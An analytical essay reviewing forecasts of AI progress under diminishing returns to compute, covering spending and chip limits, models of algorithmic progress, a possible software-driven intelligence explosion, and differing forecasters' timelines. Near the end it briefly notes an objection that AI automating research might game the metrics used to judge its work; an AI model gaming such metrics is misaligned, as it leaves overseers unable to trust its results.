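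Few people dispute that returns are sublinear. Ord bases his bleak reading of the scaling laws on this, and it is true even of the time horizon, which has grown quickly over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that among models built with the same algorithms, the horizon rises as the 0.454 power of training compute. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 4.6 times the compute. But sublinear returns don't by themselves imply a slowdown. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon still doubles about every 13 months, even with no better algorithms.

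### Money, chips and electricity

Between 2010 and 2022, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, while the number of operations hardware could perform per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, infer that spending on these runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run would spend $1 trillion on one five and a half years later.

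The leading companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't exceed the whole supply. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in 2026 that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If they took all of it, their yearly additions would triple once, then grow only as fast as the world's production of chips and construction of power plants. Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending forecasts into compute and found growth near its historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards.

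The best objection to forecasts that spending must level off is that nobody knows where the limit lies. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that compute can keep growing exponentially as long as revenue grows fast enough to justify it, and that so far revenue has. Forecasts that spending must level off therefore depend on predicting what customers will pay for better models.

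Even frozen budgets would not stop progress. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a developer with a constant yearly supply of hardware and power, who accumulates compute from year to year while the efficiency of using it doubles m times a year. After t years, the reducible loss is this fraction of its starting value:

(1 + (2^(mt) − 1) / (m · ln 2))^(−κ)

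With Chinchilla's compute exponent, κ = 0.154, the reducible loss falls by 31% in ten years if efficiency never improves. It falls by 50% if efficiency doubles every two years, and by 59% if it doubles every 16 months, a rate that researchers once measured for image recognition. Fourfold yearly growth in compute would cut the loss by 88% over the same period. The severity of the slowdown thus depends on how quickly people find better ways to use the same machines.

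### If algorithms depend on compute

The strongest reason to doubt that algorithms will fill the gap is that finding them also takes compute. Researchers have to test ideas, often in large experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow both training and research. Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a forecast. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Assuming that training and experimental compute grow together,

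growth rate of horizon = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

where ε is the 0.454 from above and growth rates are logarithmic. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates in the past, so a forecaster can skip the individual constants:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14. A milestone four doublings away would take 56 months to reach instead of 28.

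Under OpenAI's projected spending, the model forecasts that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, whereas the old trend would have reached it in 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they require occur during the period of slow growth.

The evidence for a constant ε comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and most of their horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope fits both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models fall slightly below the line. If that bend is real, returns to compute are worse than a power law predicts, and the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

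Later results have complicated the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues used METR's seven-month doubling time, but METR's fit for models since 2023 is about 129 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, and a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond that. At the faster pace, a model would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, so the date is too. But if horizon growth sped up without a matching acceleration in compute, the ratio in the forecasting equation is not constant, and the forecast depends on it being constant.

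The model also assumes that research labour, human or artificial, cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If human labour is included, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, but including AI labour could change the result a great deal.

### If AI does the research

A *software-driven intelligence explosion* would be a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no growth in compute or human staff. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI. Diminishing returns work against this loop because each improvement uses up an idea and the next one is harder to find. The acceleration can continue only if each round of progress adds enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

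*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses nearly the same equation for algorithmic progress as Whitfill and colleagues, but replaces experimental compute with research output, which people and AI models produce together. AI can raise that output through greater *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or greater *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

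An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise total output at most 5.9-fold, even with unlimited compute. If only capability improves, the supply of AI labour does not grow, so the same chips have to be spread across more tasks.

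Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research inputs:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Both must exceed one. The inputs are as follows, with growth rates in logarithmic units per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) |
| g_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) |
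| g_h | Growth in the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 |
| k | How quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 |
| σ | How easily one research task can replace another | 0.61 |

Tadepalli cannot observe the share of research that AI can do, and instead infers it from time horizons for the capability condition. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. With a k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. Only horizon growth from software counts, because compute is fixed.

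The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress. The capability returns are 3.45, so the same doubling of input raises the ceiling that human bottlenecks place on research output by a factor of about 11.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input from a range meant to cover the published evidence.

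| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and dated to estimate that probability.

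Efficiency matters most because its central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so even a modest error changes the answer, while the estimate for capability is well above it. Published estimates of efficiency growth also differ widely. An estimate based on the prices of open models is 3.2-fold a year, which would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. One that counts only improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale is about 1.1-fold a year, which gives returns of 0.10. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

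An outside observer might be unable to tell for some time whether the threshold had been crossed. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually speed up progress by only about 5%. With returns of 0.99, the median for the lower of the two returns in the simulations, each doubling would slow progress by less than 1%.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges, and the need for that compute may be the largest obstacle to an explosion. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, which makes an explosion impossible. The main open question about algorithms is therefore how far very good researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, and it can't be answered from either set of estimates. Scale-dependent algorithms could also slow progress, though Davidson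 expects the effect to be small.

### Whether the slowing measures matter

Gundlach and colleagues ask what diminishing returns do to the gap between rich and poor developers. In their model, a *meek* developer always spends $1,000 on a training run, while a frontier developer starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much every year. Both benefit from better hardware (g_h = 1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (g_a = 2.8-fold a year). With C₀ for the initial compute and g_i for the growth in spending, the difference in their losses after t years is

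A·((g_a·g_h)^t · C₀)^(−α) − A·((g_a·g_h·g_i)^t · C₀)^(−α)

Using their fitted values of A = 1070 and α = 0.155, and an initial 10^20 FLOP, gives these figures:

| Years | Frontier spending | Meek model's reducible loss | Frontier model's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
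| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks toward zero, even though the frontier developer's spending advantage keeps growing. Both models approach the same floor, so the frontier model has less and less left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that spending more may not secure a lasting lead under current training methods.

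The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion, because the ratio of the two reducible losses grows without limit. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, then after ten years the frontier model could complete tasks about seven times as long as the meek model could, and its advantage would keep growing.

Part of the same group took up this problem a year later. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as benchmark accuracy, two developers with different exponential growth rates in compute eventually converge. On a measure without a limit, apart from some irregular cases, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That rate is so slow that even a score that rises with the logarithm of compute, as Epoch AI's index roughly does, grows fast enough for the gap to keep widening.

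Their example from chess shows why both kinds of measure can be reasonable. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more computing power is worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat people, though it may still be worth a lot to someone who wants to beat other chess programs. Similarly, a firm that needs AI for a fixed set of short, routine jobs will eventually stop caring which model it uses, while a firm that wants to delegate longer and longer projects will still care.

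This is the best objection to the claim that what matters tracks the measures on which progress is slowing, but it has limits. A measure such as task length has no mathematical ceiling but can still have a practical one, because few employers need extremely long tasks done. The evidence on gaps between models doesn't settle the matter either. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, but scores on that test cannot exceed 100%, so some convergence was inevitable. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their theoretical model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can train language models to do more than imitate human text.

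How long spending can grow also depends on which measure of capability matters to customers. A developer has little reason to keep multiplying its compute if customers pay mainly for abilities on which cheaper models soon catch up, but more reason if they pay for abilities on which the gap persists, because investment then protects its lead. The claims about spending and about which measure matters are therefore likely to be both right or both wrong.

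### Two earlier forecasts of a slowdown

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often models would write correct computer programs if developers simply spent more on training them.

| Training budget | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | About 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | About 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | About 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

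Beyond $100 million, each tenfold increase in the budget removes about a fifth of the remaining errors. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.1, so halving the errors takes about a thousand times the money.

This projection was reasonable for larger versions of the same model used in the same way, but it was out of date as a forecast of what AI would achieve when it appeared, because record scores already exceeded its figures. CSET attributed the higher scores to more inventive ways of using existing models, and concluded that ingenuity can beat large investments. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning later extended that pattern. The test also had a maximum score, so it could not measure the move from short programs to software tasks that take people hours. CSET acknowledged that small gains might unlock valuable or dangerous capabilities.

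CSET also saw early signs that growth in the compute used for the largest models was slowing. Since then, OpenAI's total research compute kept growing exponentially through 2025, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that individual training runs may have grown more slowly than total research compute.

The November 2024 reports went further and suggested that scaling had stalled. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Google employees said the next Gemini model was improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic had fallen behind schedule on Claude 3.5 Opus. OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but in the end it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

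That last detail is less damning than it seems, because modest gains are expected late in a training run. The last three quarters of a run multiply the number of tokens by four. In the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, this cuts the data term by 32% and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

The reports were right that pretraining was yielding little at the time. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which scored lower on the capability index than o1, although o1's pretraining loss was no better than GPT-4o's. The reports also correctly described the companies' turn toward further training and longer reasoning. But progress as a whole had not stalled. Epoch AI estimates that its pace nearly doubled about seven months before the reports appeared. The lull in pretraining was also temporary, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

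Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, responded to the reports by declaring a return to an age of discovery. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dates the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and expects an age of research to follow. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains at Anthropic fits this view. OpenAI's sudden improvement fits it less well if the main cause was a backlog of computing capacity.

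### How forecasters get to different dates

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how many forecasters revised their forecast dates in November 2026 after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about how much AI can contribute to algorithmic progress.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that a software-only feedback loop will take off within three years. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement with fixed compute and a roughly fixed supply of real data, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify high confidence. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance of such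 a takeoff above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

Patel has moved toward Kokotajlo's position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), Patel was "moderately bearish" about the short term. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) now predicts AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, and persistent trial and error with known ideas often succeeds, even without deep new theory.

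Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months before. In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do 26% of research tasks alone would raise research output at most 2.2-fold, so a doubled pace is consistent with the model. But leading a task is not the same as doing it alone. Compute and staff are also growing, and the faster pace doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if they stopped growing.

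Cindy Wu objected that much of the difficulty is defining metrics that AI cannot game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good metrics exist, such as pretraining loss on unseen text and the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Loss is a weaker metric than it seems, because it did not reflect any of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The video game test is better because it measures the ability to learn, which is weaker in current models than in people.

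Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will greatly speed up research but rejects Patel's conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts models with superhuman engineering skills within a few years, though he doubts that easier experiments will make models "dramatically different in nature".

All of these forecasts are consistent with diminishing returns to compute, and the forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. Suppose an explosion would bring full automation by the end of 2029, and that without one, automation is equally likely to arrive at any time in the following 30 years. The median date is then 2041 if the chance of an explosion is 20%, 2036 if it is 35%, and 2029 if it is 50%.
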